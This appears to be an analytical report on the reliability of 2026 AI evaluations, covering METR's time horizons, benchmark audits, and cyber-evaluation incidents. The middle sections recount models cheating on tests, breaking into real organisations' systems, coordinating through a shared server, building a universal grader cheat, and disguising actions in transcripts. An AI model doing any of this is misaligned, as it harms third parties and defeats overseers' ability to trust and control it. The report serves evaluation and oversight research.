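Leaving out failed attempts also biases the results, because the people who gave up might have needed far longer than those who finished. When ErnestScribbler accounted for them, horizons rose by 28% to 47%. METR, however, believes its human times are too long because contractors don't know the project as well as someone who works on it every day. These biases partly offset each other, but nobody knows by how much. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the sample of people is so small and biased, and the tasks so unrealistic, that the results mean almost nothing. That conclusion is too strong for the trend, which held up in ErnestScribbler's checks, but the criticism is a good reason not to treat "12 hours" as a fact about ordinary work.

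The cost also rises as models become able to do longer tasks. One attempt at a month-long task of 160 hours would cost $24,000, and three attempts at each of fifty such tasks would cost $3.6 million. If horizons double every four months, the human time needed to measure the same number of tasks at the limit of a model's ability grows eightfold in a year.

### Three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating was the main difficulty with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in its tests of Sol before June 2026 than in any other public model it had run in the same harness. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In some attempts, Sol made intermediate submissions with hidden code that revealed the secret tests. In another task, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

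| How METR counts cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest value is about 24 times the lowest. That gap equals more than a year of progress, even at a doubling time of 89 days, the fastest rate METR found in January.

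Each rule has a flaw. Counting the attempts as successes gives Sol credit for work it didn't do. Counting them as failures assumes that Sol couldn't have solved the tasks honestly, but in Cursor's audit, Claude Opus 4.8 could apparently solve most of the tasks whose solutions it had looked up. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several long tasks, which matter most for measuring such a strong model. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR therefore didn't consider any of the three values a robust measurement, and by mid-August it had added none of them to its results page.

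All three values also depend on finding the cheating. METR uses language models, keyword searches and its own reading to flag suspicious attempts among the roughly one thousand in an evaluation. Several people then check each flagged attempt and decide whether to change its score. They have to understand the task well enough to tell a clever solution from a forbidden one, even when the instructions don't make the difference clear. Any cheating that goes undetected counts as a success. OpenAI gave METR access to Sol's private reasoning, which can help show what the model was trying to do, but an outsider with only the final results could not repeat these decisions.

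Even careful review can't show what Sol would have done without the shortcut. To find out, METR would have to repair the environments and rerun the tasks, as Scale AI did with SWE-bench Pro. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often models cheat.

METR nevertheless concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and couldn't fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but some of the evidence came from the company under evaluation.

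### Donors, developers and the reward for admitting mistakes

METR asks for donations and depends on developers for early access to their models. For the Sol evaluation, it signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. The two had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR says it didn't change any conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block risk conclusions that relied on private information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, and its earlier report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max included the same warning.

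By November 2026, METR had obtained the right to disclose when a developer removes something. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe the missing evidence in general terms. Readers therefore know how much they have to take on trust, but they can't check whether that evidence supports the conclusions.

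Developers can refuse access to an evaluator that embarrasses them, so METR has a reason to be cautious about criticising them. Admitting its own mistakes is less risky. METR had already published its data and code, so someone else could have found the regularization error, which would have hurt METR's reputation more than correcting it did. The corrected results also stayed within the published confidence intervals and didn't change the overall findings. Admitting that the whole trend was wrong would have harmed METR much more, and it hasn't yet had to do that.

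METR is concerned about AI risk, so a dramatic chart also helps its cause, but its revisions haven't consistently served that interest. The January update made progress look faster, while the March correction shortened the longest horizons. METR could have promoted Sol's 270 hours as a record, but instead explained why nobody should rely on the figure.

### What forecasters do with the figures

The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes optimists who cite METR's time-horizon chart as proof that human-level AI is near, and people worried about safety who cite it as a warning. Company executives have also changed strategy because AI might eventually replace whole departments, although the chart doesn't measure jobs.

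Forecasters extrapolate METR's trend, and the result depends heavily on which year they start from. METR's January figures imply that horizons have grown by a factor of 3.6 a year since 2019, about 7 a year since 2023, or about 17 a year since 2024. One forecaster, in the post *METR Time Horizons*, estimated the current rate at about a factor of 10 a year and took that as a sign that artificial general intelligence could be about three years away, but expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027.

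Few other sources can confirm or correct such forecasts. In Costa's sample of public evidence on AI progress, 52 of the 71 measurements (73%) came from METR's Time Horizon 1.1. These 52 share the same tasks and methods, so a mistake like the one in March can affect all of them. Costa doesn't blame METR for this, and notes that METR's openness about its limitations made the audit possible.

Results from real work suggest that METR's horizons are too long for everyday research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October its agents completed 46% of internal research tasks that take people two to four hours, and 35% of those that take four to eight hours. METR's curve for Opus 4.6, released eight months earlier, predicts about 70% and 60% for METR's own tasks of those lengths. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such data that the gap between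 forecasts and real work is widening.

The growth in OpenAI's figures is less of a problem for METR. In March the two success rates were 23% and 13%. Putting both months into METR's formula, with a typical length for each group of tasks, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 10 minutes in October, a doubling time of about five months. This calculation is rough because it uses only two points for each month. Naam finds much slower growth at 80% reliability. OpenAI estimated the task lengths and successes itself, and outsiders can't check them.

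METR published a larger update on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, acknowledge in their full title that these abilities are "getting harder to measure". The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities kept improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

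The new tasks address the complaint that METR tested only tidy problems that a program can score, but their results are harder to check. An outsider can rerun a test program, but to find out whether METR's staff judged the designs fairly, they would need the designs, the marking instructions and a second group of experts.

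## Cyber evaluations in 2026 that reached real computer systems

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic discovered that some of their models had broken into other organisations' computers during cyber evaluations. Both companies had believed that the test environments had no route to the internet. METR, by contrast, knew where GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts had taken place, though it couldn't settle how to count the ones that cheated.

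These evaluations are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a secret piece of text, the flag. Developers switch off the filters that normally block attacks to learn what the model could do without them, so the test environment becomes the main protection for everyone else.

### Anthropic's open connection

Irregular, a contractor, builds and helps run some of Anthropic's cyber evaluations. The prompts told Claude that its surroundings were simulated and that it had no internet access, but the machines were online. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither company noticed the mistake until late July, although the earliest incidents date from April.

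Claude broke into the systems of three organisations in six runs. In four of these runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its practice target, an invented company that shared its name with a real website. It attacked the real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public registry. The registry's security systems removed it after about an hour, but by then it had run on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. In the sixth run, an internal research model also failed to reach its target, scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact hadn't noticed anything.

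Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' values. The open connection fits that view, but Opus 4.7's behaviour fits it less well. Opus realised in all four runs that the system was real and kept attacking, twice because it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 noted that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026. Only the research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

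Problems can also occur when a developer knows that an environment is online. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the institute had given the model internet access on purpose.

Anthropic admits that checking every route to the internet before the evaluations began would have helped. A simple check might have been enough in its case, such as trying to open an outside website from inside the environment. OpenAI's environment would have passed that check because it had no direct internet connection.

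### Four warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI (2026) first described its environment on 21 July, calling it "highly isolated". Agents could use the network only to install software packages from an internal server. But that server could reach the internet, and many agents shared it. The agents found ways to get online through it and leave each other messages on it.

ExploitGym is an evaluation of 898 tasks in which an agent must attack a program through a specified weakness. Between 11 and 13 July, agents working on these tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, then announced it on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI linked the intrusion to the evaluation on 20 July and announced the link the next day.

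In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI disclosed that its staff had seen signs of trouble much earlier:

| Date | What staff saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | The July responders' leaders were unaware of the board |
| 27 June | An alert, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents using the message board | On-call staff advised that the run could continue |
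| 5 July | A server failure, and signs that agents had taken administrator control | Staff rebuilt the server, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual account activity | Staff stopped the ExploitGym runs |

Agents first reached the internet through the server on 26 May, 54 days before OpenAI stopped the runs. After the rebuild in July, they regained internet access within two days.

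In its first announcement, OpenAI credited its own security team with discovering the activity. But according to the technical report, the alert came six days after the Hugging Face break-in ended, and it concerned what agents were doing to OpenAI's own systems. Staff found the link to Hugging Face only when they investigated the alert.

By late June, people at OpenAI knew that agents were using the server to communicate. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders who handled the July failure didn't know this, so they treated the failure as an ordinary security problem and fixed the flaws they had found.

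OpenAI now has software that monitors models' private reasoning, and believes the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but a monitoring tool also raised an alert on 27 June, and the people who answered it let the run continue. OpenAI addresses that problem more directly with a new rule that responders should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

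### Tasks with no solution

Many of these runs went wrong after a model met a task it couldn't do as intended. Two of Anthropic's three incidents began with a practice target that Claude couldn't reach. At OpenAI, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were ones no model had ever solved, though such tasks made up only 22% of ExploitGym (198 of 898). ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be attacked in the intended way.

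A model loses a point for an impossible task on SWE-bench Pro. In a cyber evaluation, such a task can also lead a persistent model with its safeguards off to look for another way to pass. OpenAI had trained the model responsible for most of the break-in to be persistent, and found that agents were more likely to join the message board when they were allowed to work longer. Removing broken tasks would therefore make the evaluation safer as well as more accurate.

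### Searching old transcripts

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. It had identified all three incidents by the next day. It told Irregular and began notifying the affected organisations on 27 July, and published its account on 30 July.

The review covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and six of them were harmful, or about one in 23,500. A random sample of 1,000 transcripts would have had only a 4% chance of including any of the six. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, Anthropic would have had to read about 55,000. Finding events this rare requires searching every transcript, whereas a small sample would have exposed the errors in FrontierMath.

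Anthropic doesn't explain how it searched, how many hours the work took or how many incidents it might have missed. Given the speed of the review, software must have done most of the reading. OpenAI reviewed the reasoning, actions and outputs from millions of training and evaluation runs, and it didn't publish the cost or the staff time either.

OpenAI believed it had shut down the family of research models involved by 23 July, but it then found another version of the model still running on 29 July. It had stopped all training of the main model on 25 July. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) describes a broader pause, and OpenAI later said that many other workloads would stay paused until it had moved them to stricter environments.

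Anthropic paused its external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, according to Gizmodo, gave no date for resuming them. It paused its in-house tests only briefly. OODA Loop reports that Anthropic also suspended its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and that some still needed a manual review or better monitoring at the end of August. Anthropic told Axios that it wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the environments (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

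Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. News reports mention this alongside the pauses, but Fortune (2026) reports that the move began in April, three months before the review, so it can't be counted as a result of the review.

### What METR and Redwood could check

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, to examine the agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published the same day as OpenAI's report, describes about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

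Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits, spoke with nine researchers, and received about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' private reasoning. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models, or roughly $300 per transcript. At that rate, reviewing Anthropic's 141,006 transcripts would cost more than $40 million. Most of Anthropic's transcripts were probably shorter, and METR did far more than search, but the comparison suggests that nobody could examine a whole archive this closely.

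On their first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that the data was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which overlapped with the first set. To check the larger set, they picked 100 messages at random and checked whether it included the agents that wrote them. They concluded that it covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the main message board. This test is a good model for other outside auditors, who usually have to trust the company to hand over everything relevant.

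OpenAI limited the investigation in other ways. It set the period, from 26 June to 13 July, and could remove any information that wasn't already public. METR says its report notes any removal that was important to its conclusions. The investigators couldn't run the model that had done most of the damage. They also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, although Sol agents had taken part in the attack. They caught Sol making mistakes, such as overlooking a large amount of data for a chart, and couldn't rule out that it had misled them deliberately.

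The agreed scope also left out the May events, OpenAI's safeguards and the company's own investigation. METR's report therefore confirms a good deal about what the agents did but nothing about why OpenAI took so long to stop them. OpenAI is the only source for the dates of the missed warnings.

The two accounts mostly agree where they overlap, but they differ on two points. The first is what the agents were looking for at Hugging Face. In July, OpenAI said the agents were looking for the test solutions. METR found that most of the effort went into learning how the automatic grader worked, because many agents already had the correct flag but expected the grader to reject it unless they had obtained it in the intended way. In its August summary, OpenAI accepts much of this but still calls looking up solutions a primary driver. If METR is right, hiding the solutions better wouldn't have removed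 the agents' main motive.

OpenAI and METR also differ on whether the records are reliable. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of its set, in which agents had disguised some of their actions. All the cases it found were small tests, and it saw no sign that an agent had erased the record of its earlier actions. The two organizations may be describing different logs, but anyone auditing an evaluation from its transcripts now has to ask whether the model could have altered them.

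No outside report of this kind accompanied Anthropic's disclosure. At the end of August, the company was still planning an independent review with METR.

### Reasons to disclose and reasons not to look

OpenAI had little to gain from staying silent about the Hugging Face breach. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement, and its evidence included the name of OpenAI's server. If investigators had traced the attack first, OpenAI would have had to explain both the accident and its silence. The August report is better evidence of openness than the disclosure of the breach, because outsiders would have struggled to discover that staff saw warnings in May and June.

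The organisations Anthropic reached hadn't detected the break-ins, which would have made it easier for the company to keep quiet. Once Anthropic had told them, though, the news might have come out anyway. OpenAI's announcement nine days earlier also made disclosure less damaging, because Anthropic could present its own incidents as milder. Its post ends with a list of the differences.

Disclosure still carries risks. The Record expected questions about liability, and customers may hesitate to trust a company that lost track of its own tests. But an admission like this also advertises what a model can do. OpenAI's first post described "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and invited security teams to apply for access to its models.

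The bigger problem is that companies can't disclose incidents they haven't looked for. Anthropic's three incidents would probably still be unknown if it hadn't gone back through its transcripts, and a competitor that never checks its own can truthfully say it knows of none. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler rightly cautions that two disclosures don't establish a pattern across the industry. But a company's silence is weak evidence of safety unless it has done a similar review.

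METR acknowledges that it considered whether a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting outside investigators, and that this influenced its decisions about editing and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions.

### Scores from the same environments

The July ExploitGym runs can't be scored in the normal way. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents developed a universal cheat in less than four hours, which let them get the correct flag for any task without attacking the target. The agents thought the grader would also check their method, but OpenAI's version checked only the flag and would have accepted the cheat.

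The tasks that no earlier model has solved could help identify scores that need checking. A model that solved all the other tasks would score 700 out of 898, or 78%. A higher score would mean that the model had either solved some of the remaining tasks legitimately or found a way around them, so someone should read the transcripts before publishing the score.

Miller's formula for the standard error assumes that results on different tasks are independent, but these agents shared tools and answers on the message board and sometimes teamed up with others working on the same task. Their pass rate would describe the group rather than a single agent, and the formula's error bars would be too narrow.

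Anthropic's evaluation scores could be too high or too low. A model that is online can look up a published solution, as coding agents did on SWE-bench Pro, and score too high. A model that can't reach its practice target will fail a task it might have solved. In a safety test, a score that is too low is worse because the developer may then choose safeguards that are too weak. Anthropic counted the runs in which Claude broke into real systems, but not those in which it used the open connection harmlessly. It also hasn't said whether any published score came from the affected environments.

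These runs are also a poor guide to how often the released products would attack anything. In OpenAI's preliminary tests, agents attempting ExploitGym were more than 100 times less likely to compromise its infrastructure when run with the harness and instructions customers get. OpenAI took this measurement itself, and outsiders would need both the tasks and the unfiltered models to repeat it.

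## Audits of many benchmarks at once, and what auditing costs

The audits of SWE-bench, FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) each covered one benchmark and depended on experts who understood its tasks. In 2026, researchers began using language models to look for faults in many benchmarks at once. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) examined 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and reported major issues in 25.7% of the tasks.

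### How Auto Benchmark Audit works

The tool Auto Benchmark Audit (ABA) starts from a benchmark's name and web address. One agent downloads the code, data and paper, works out what counts as a single task, and writes a script that produces a file for each task. Each file contains the instructions a model would receive, the reference answer, and the locations of the tests and the reference solution.

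A second agent then audits each task in a fresh session. It runs on Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, and compares the task's instructions with the grader's requirements. In static mode, it reads only the task's files. In transcript mode, it also reads the records of agents that attempted the task, which can expose faults that appear only when the task is run. The survey of 168 benchmarks used static mode.

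The auditor sorts each issue into one of three types. These examples come from Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of 89 tasks that agents carry out on a command line:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Instruction | The agent must make an emulated Windows 3.11 machine accept keyboard input from a program. The test works only through a connection at one particular file path, which the instructions don't give. |
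| Environment | The task depends on a YouTube video that may not always be available. |
| Evaluation | The test fails any solution that leaves an extra file in the folder, a rule the instructions don't mention. |

To judge severity, the auditor imagines giving only the instructions to five competent developers. If most of them would produce a solution that the tests accept, the task scores 0. A task that is clear but extremely hard also scores 0. A task scores 1, a minor issue, if the developers could find the expected solution only with deliberate work, such as searching the project's history. It scores 2, a major issue, if no amount of expertise would make up for what is missing or wrong.

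ABA gave a 2 to pylint-4551 and sympy-18199, the two tasks OpenAI had used as examples of unfair tests in SWE-bench Verified. It did not search the web or the projects' histories, but the underlying model may have seen discussion of these well-known tasks in training.

### Results by subject

The 168 benchmarks come from the announcements of five recent models and from the papers on benchmarks that the NeurIPS conference accepted in 2025.

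| Subject | Tasks audited | Major issue | Minor issue at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 3,060 | 13.2% | 8.1% |
| Coding | 5,041 | 14.1% | 14.2% |
| Retrieval | 2,210 | 17.1% | 21.1% |
| Agents and tool use | 3,337 | 20.6% | 20.3% |
| Images and text | 8,330 | 24.7% | 13.3% |
| Science | 3,233 | 25.7% | 16.8% |
| Professional work | 1,160 | 38.4% | 24.4% |
| Medicine | 4,014 | 41.5% | 13.3% |
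| Safety and alignment | 3,900 | 42.2% | 15.7% |
| All | 34,285 | 25.7% | 15.1% |

Mathematics problems usually have a single answer and need no environment, so less can go wrong. About 65% of their major issues are in the wording of the question. In safety benchmarks, about half of the issues concern grading, which often relies on another language model to apply a marking scheme.

A few benchmarks considerably raise the highest figures. Three of the 17 medical benchmarks (MedChain, ClinBench and CGBench) account for 785 of the 1,664 medical tasks with major issues, and without them the medical share falls from 41.5% to 28.2%. In the safety group, ABA flagged 115 of the 116 tasks in one benchmark and 197 of 200 in another. When nearly every task in a benchmark has a major issue, the most likely cause is either a fault the tasks share, such as a faulty common grader, or a benchmark that doesn't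 suit ABA's method. Without the four safety benchmarks with the highest rates, the safety share falls to 33.7%, still well above the share for mathematics.

ABA also audited only a sample of most large benchmarks, often 200 tasks, so the 25.7% applies only to the tasks it audited, not to every task in the 168 benchmarks. On HLE, it found major issues in 137 of 500 questions, or 27%. Alibaba's corrected version apparently changed the wording or answer of a similar share of questions, 26%.

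### False alarms and missed defects

To estimate ABA's precision, the share of its findings that are right, Wang and colleagues reviewed 56 of its major findings by hand and fully agreed with 73% of them. If 73% of the flagged tasks really had major issues, the overall share of tasks with major issues would fall from 25.7% to about 19% (0.73 × 25.7%).

This correction is rough. With only 56 findings, the 95% confidence interval for the precision runs from about 60% to 83%, so the corrected share could be anywhere from 15% to 21%. The precision is also per finding, not per task. ABA reported 14,024 major issues in 8,819 tasks, and a task with two findings can still be faulty if one of them is wrong. If the reviewers' partial agreement counts too, the precision rises to 91% and the corrected share to 23%. But the sample came from 12 prominent benchmarks, none of them in the medical or safety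 groups, where ABA flagged the most problems.

The correction also leaves out the defects that ABA missed. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had proposed repairs without seeing ABA's findings, and the repairs dealt with 21 separate issues that could have confused an agent. In transcript mode, ABA had found 14 of them, a recall of 67%, or 17 if partial matches count. The two kinds of error can be combined:

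share of tasks with defects = share flagged × precision / recall

With a precision of 0.73 and a recall of 0.67, the share would be 25.7% × 0.73 / 0.67, or 28%. False alarms raise the measured share and missed defects lower it, so the original 25.7% may not be far off.

Static mode probably misses more than a third of defects, though. It found major issues in only 21 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, where OpenAI's engineers had found serious faults in at least 82, so it caught at most about a quarter of those. On SWE-bench Pro, it found major issues in 85 tasks and minor ones in another 142. That makes 227 in total, which is between the 200 and 249 tasks that OpenAI judged broken in its two reviews. ABA and OpenAI may therefore have noticed many of the same faults and disagreed about how serious they were, but nobody outside OpenAI can check, because it hasn't published its list of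 broken tasks.

Giving the auditor transcripts of agents' attempts raised the share of tasks it flagged for major issues by an average of 8.5 percentage points across eight benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, the reviewers agreed with 92% of a sample of 25 major findings from transcript mode. Wang and colleagues found that this mode also flagged a fair number of tasks that the agents had passed, which suggests that the auditor was not simply blaming the task when an agent failed.

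### BenchGuard's single prompt

ABA's agents explore files on their own. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchGuard, a simpler tool that puts a task's instructions, reference solution, grader and environment settings into one prompt and asks a model to check them against each other. Five models do this separately, and BenchGuard pools their findings.

In ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, the audit found 12 defects that the benchmark's creators confirmed. In one task, the agent must analyse a recording made at 1,000 measurements a second, but the reference solution reads a different file, made at 100. In another, the agent must list drugs in SMILES, a notation that writes molecules as strings of characters, but the grader looks for ordinary drug names. Both mismatches remained after a review involving nine subject experts.

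The 12 defects can't be used to measure how much BenchGuard misses, because the auditing discovered them. To measure that, Tu and colleagues used 50 bioinformatics tasks from another benchmark, BIXBench. Experts had revised 17 of these tasks, correcting 24 issues. The five models together identified 20 of the 24 issues, and the best single model, Claude Opus 4.6, identified 13. The revised set comes from Phylo, a company that four of BenchGuard's six authors belong to, but the experts made their revisions independently of the tool.

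One reference solution silently drops two samples that the instructions never mention. The experts had missed this, but all five models flagged it.

With the same model, ABA found 15 of the 24 issues in BIXBench and BenchGuard found 13. Each tool found 10 of the 12 issues in ScienceAgentBench. The two-issue difference is too small to show that letting an agent explore the files works better. Using five models instead of one made a larger difference.

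The five models produced 383 findings for the 50 tasks, which is a lot for a benchmark's maintainers to read. Tu and colleagues took under an hour to sort the 272 findings that matched no known issue, or about 13 seconds each. That is enough time to dismiss obvious quibbles but not to decide whether a statistical method is correct.

### What benchmark papers disclose

These tools need a benchmark's files, but many readers have only the paper. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) began the audit reported in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* after finding two SWE-bench Verified scores, about ten points apart, for nominally the same model. They spent an afternoon reading both reports and the benchmark's code and still couldn't tell which score to cite.

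They read the papers that introduced eight agent benchmarks and four static ones, along with each benchmark's code repository. Each paper got 1 for full disclosure, 0.5 for partial disclosure and 0 for none, on up to five subjects:

| Average score | Agent benchmarks | Static benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version, tasks and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness and environment | 0.44 | Not applicable |
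| Model settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Breakdown of failures | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Overall | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the eight agent papers reported the cost of running the models or identified the exact environment by its digest, a fingerprint that changes whenever the contents do. Several gave only a label, which the environment's owner can later attach to a new version.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the harness scores pull down the average for agent papers, but in their own table, removing those scores would lower the average slightly, to 0.36. The cost scores pull it down most, and without them the agent papers would average 0.47.

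One person scored all the papers in a single pass, and some scores look inconsistent. The scoring rules give full marks for model settings if a paper names the sampling method and the number of attempts per task. The original SWE-bench paper does both but got half marks, while the paper for another benchmark, AgentBench, got full marks for much the same information. Full marks would raise SWE-bench's overall score from 0.20 to 0.30 but the average for the eight papers by only about 0.01, so the averages are more reliable than the scores for individual papers. But the averages are weak evidence about the rest of the literature, because the twelve papers were chosen for being well known.

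Every zero in the audit marked an omission rather than a false statement. Moghadasi and Ghaderi conclude that stricter peer review would help less than harnesses that automatically record each run in full, and they supply small patches that make two harnesses do this.

### Studies of outdated models

Even a well-documented evaluation can mislead readers if the model it tested was already out of date. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched OpenAlex, a database of academic publications, for papers that test language models on practical tasks in fields such as medicine, law, education and coding. The search returned 112,303 papers dated from 2022 to early 2026, of which 18,574 met their criteria. They used a DeepSeek model for most of the reading.

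They compared the best model in each paper with the best one available when its researchers ran their tests. They measured the gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale on which GPT-5 scores 150. In the median paper, the best model was 10.45 points behind, more than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about 4 points a year.

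Most of the 10.45-point gap depends on guesses about when testing took place. Only 18.4% of the papers available in full text gave a testing date. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Researchers who record dates may also be more careful to use recent models, or most testing may happen much more than 180 days before publication. In the second case, the study compares many papers with models that didn't exist when the testing was done. The direction of the result is the same either way, but its size is very uncertain.

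Many papers also refer only to "ChatGPT", which the main analysis treats as GPT-3.5. Accounting for each paper's date lowers the median gap to 9.01 points.

Testing an old model matters less if a paper limits its claims to that model, but an estimated 52.5% of the abstracts drew conclusions about AI or language models in general. Of the full papers on models with a reasoning setting, only 21.2% reported whether it was on. A doctor who reads that "AI" fails at diagnosis may not realise that the study tested a small, cheap model with reasoning turned off.

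Gringras and Salahshoor didn't rerun any of the studies, so they can't say how many conclusions would no longer hold with a newer model. The strongest model also isn't always the right one to test. A study of the free chatbot that patients use can be more useful to a hospital than a study of an expensive model that few of them have tried.

### What checking costs

Manually auditing a benchmark can take hundreds or thousands of expert reviews, where one review is one person reading one task. OpenAI needed 5,097 reviews for the original SWE-bench, at least 828 for SWE-bench Verified and 1,430 for SWE-bench Pro.

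OpenAI hasn't published the hours or cost of its SWE-bench Pro review. If each of the 1,430 reviews took half an hour and an engineer's time costs $150 an hour, the rate METR has used for skilled work, the total would be about $107,000, or $430 for each of the 249 tasks the engineers judged broken. The total would be about $54,000 at 15 minutes per review and $215,000 at an hour. Half an hour may be too low, since Scale AI's engineers spent 404 hours on checks that led to 480 repaired or discarded tasks, or about 50 minutes for each one.

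| Work | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's review of the original SWE-bench | 5,097 reviews | $382,000 (estimate) |
| OpenAI's 2026 review of SWE-bench Verified | At least 828 reviews | At least $62,000 (estimate) |
| OpenAI's engineers on SWE-bench Pro | 1,430 reviews | $107,000 (estimate) |
| Scale AI's checks of SWE-bench Pro | 404 hours | $61,000 (estimate) |
| ABA on SWE-bench Verified | 500 tasks | About $210 |
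| ABA on all 168 benchmarks | 34,285 tasks | $21,000 (estimate) |
| BenchGuard with five models on BIXBench | 50 tasks | $14.38 |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | 21,730 attempts | About $40,000 |

All the estimates for human work use the same assumptions. Wang and colleagues report that ABA costs an average of about $0.60 per task in static mode, ranging from $0.40 to $0.80 across six benchmarks. BenchGuard cost about $0.29 per task for all five models.

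The price of a machine audit doesn't include checking its results. Auditing the 731 tasks of SWE-bench Pro with ABA would cost about $300. If one engineer then spent half an hour on each of the 227 flagged tasks, that would cost another $17,000. For the whole survey, checking the 8,819 tasks with major issues would cost about $660,000, more than thirty times as much as finding them. A machine audit still saves a good deal of money, because engineers don't have to read the tasks it doesn't flag. But some of those tasks have defects too, as the comparison with OpenAI's review of SWE-bench Verified showed.

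Rerunning models is another kind of check, and it costs more per task. Kapoor and Stroebl (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine benchmarks in the same harness, for about $1.84 per attempt. Using one harness let them compare settings directly, and in most runs higher reasoning effort reduced accuracy. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a median cost of roughly $800 to run one agent on eight of the leaderboard's benchmarks. Variation in cost is hard to study elsewhere, since the Terminal-Bench 2 leaderboard doesn't provide enough detail to calculate what each run cost.

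### Who pays and who gains

The people who pay for an audit rarely get most of the benefit. Kapoor and Stroebl released every log from their runs, so anyone can study how the agents behaved, or give the logs to an auditor in transcript mode, without paying for the runs again. Wang and colleagues, at two universities and the company Together AI, released all their findings. Benchmark authors get a free list of repairs to make, and developers can use the findings to argue that their scores should be higher.

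A benchmark's developers are in the best position to pay for an audit. Auditing a 500-task benchmark with ABA costs $200 to $400, less than the median cost of running one agent on the leaderboard's eight benchmarks. Repairs are also easiest before release, because changing a task later makes new scores hard to compare with old ones. An owner who keeps the tasks secret has to run the audit, or arrange for someone else to, because outsiders don't have the files. Sending the answer key to another company's model creates a new way for the key to leak.

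Publishing the findings can also make a benchmark less reliable. A finding about an unfair test usually states the detail that the instructions leave out, such as the file path in the Windows 3.11 task. A model that learns this detail in training could pass the task without becoming more capable. Benchmark maintainers therefore need to repair a task soon after someone publishes its flaw.

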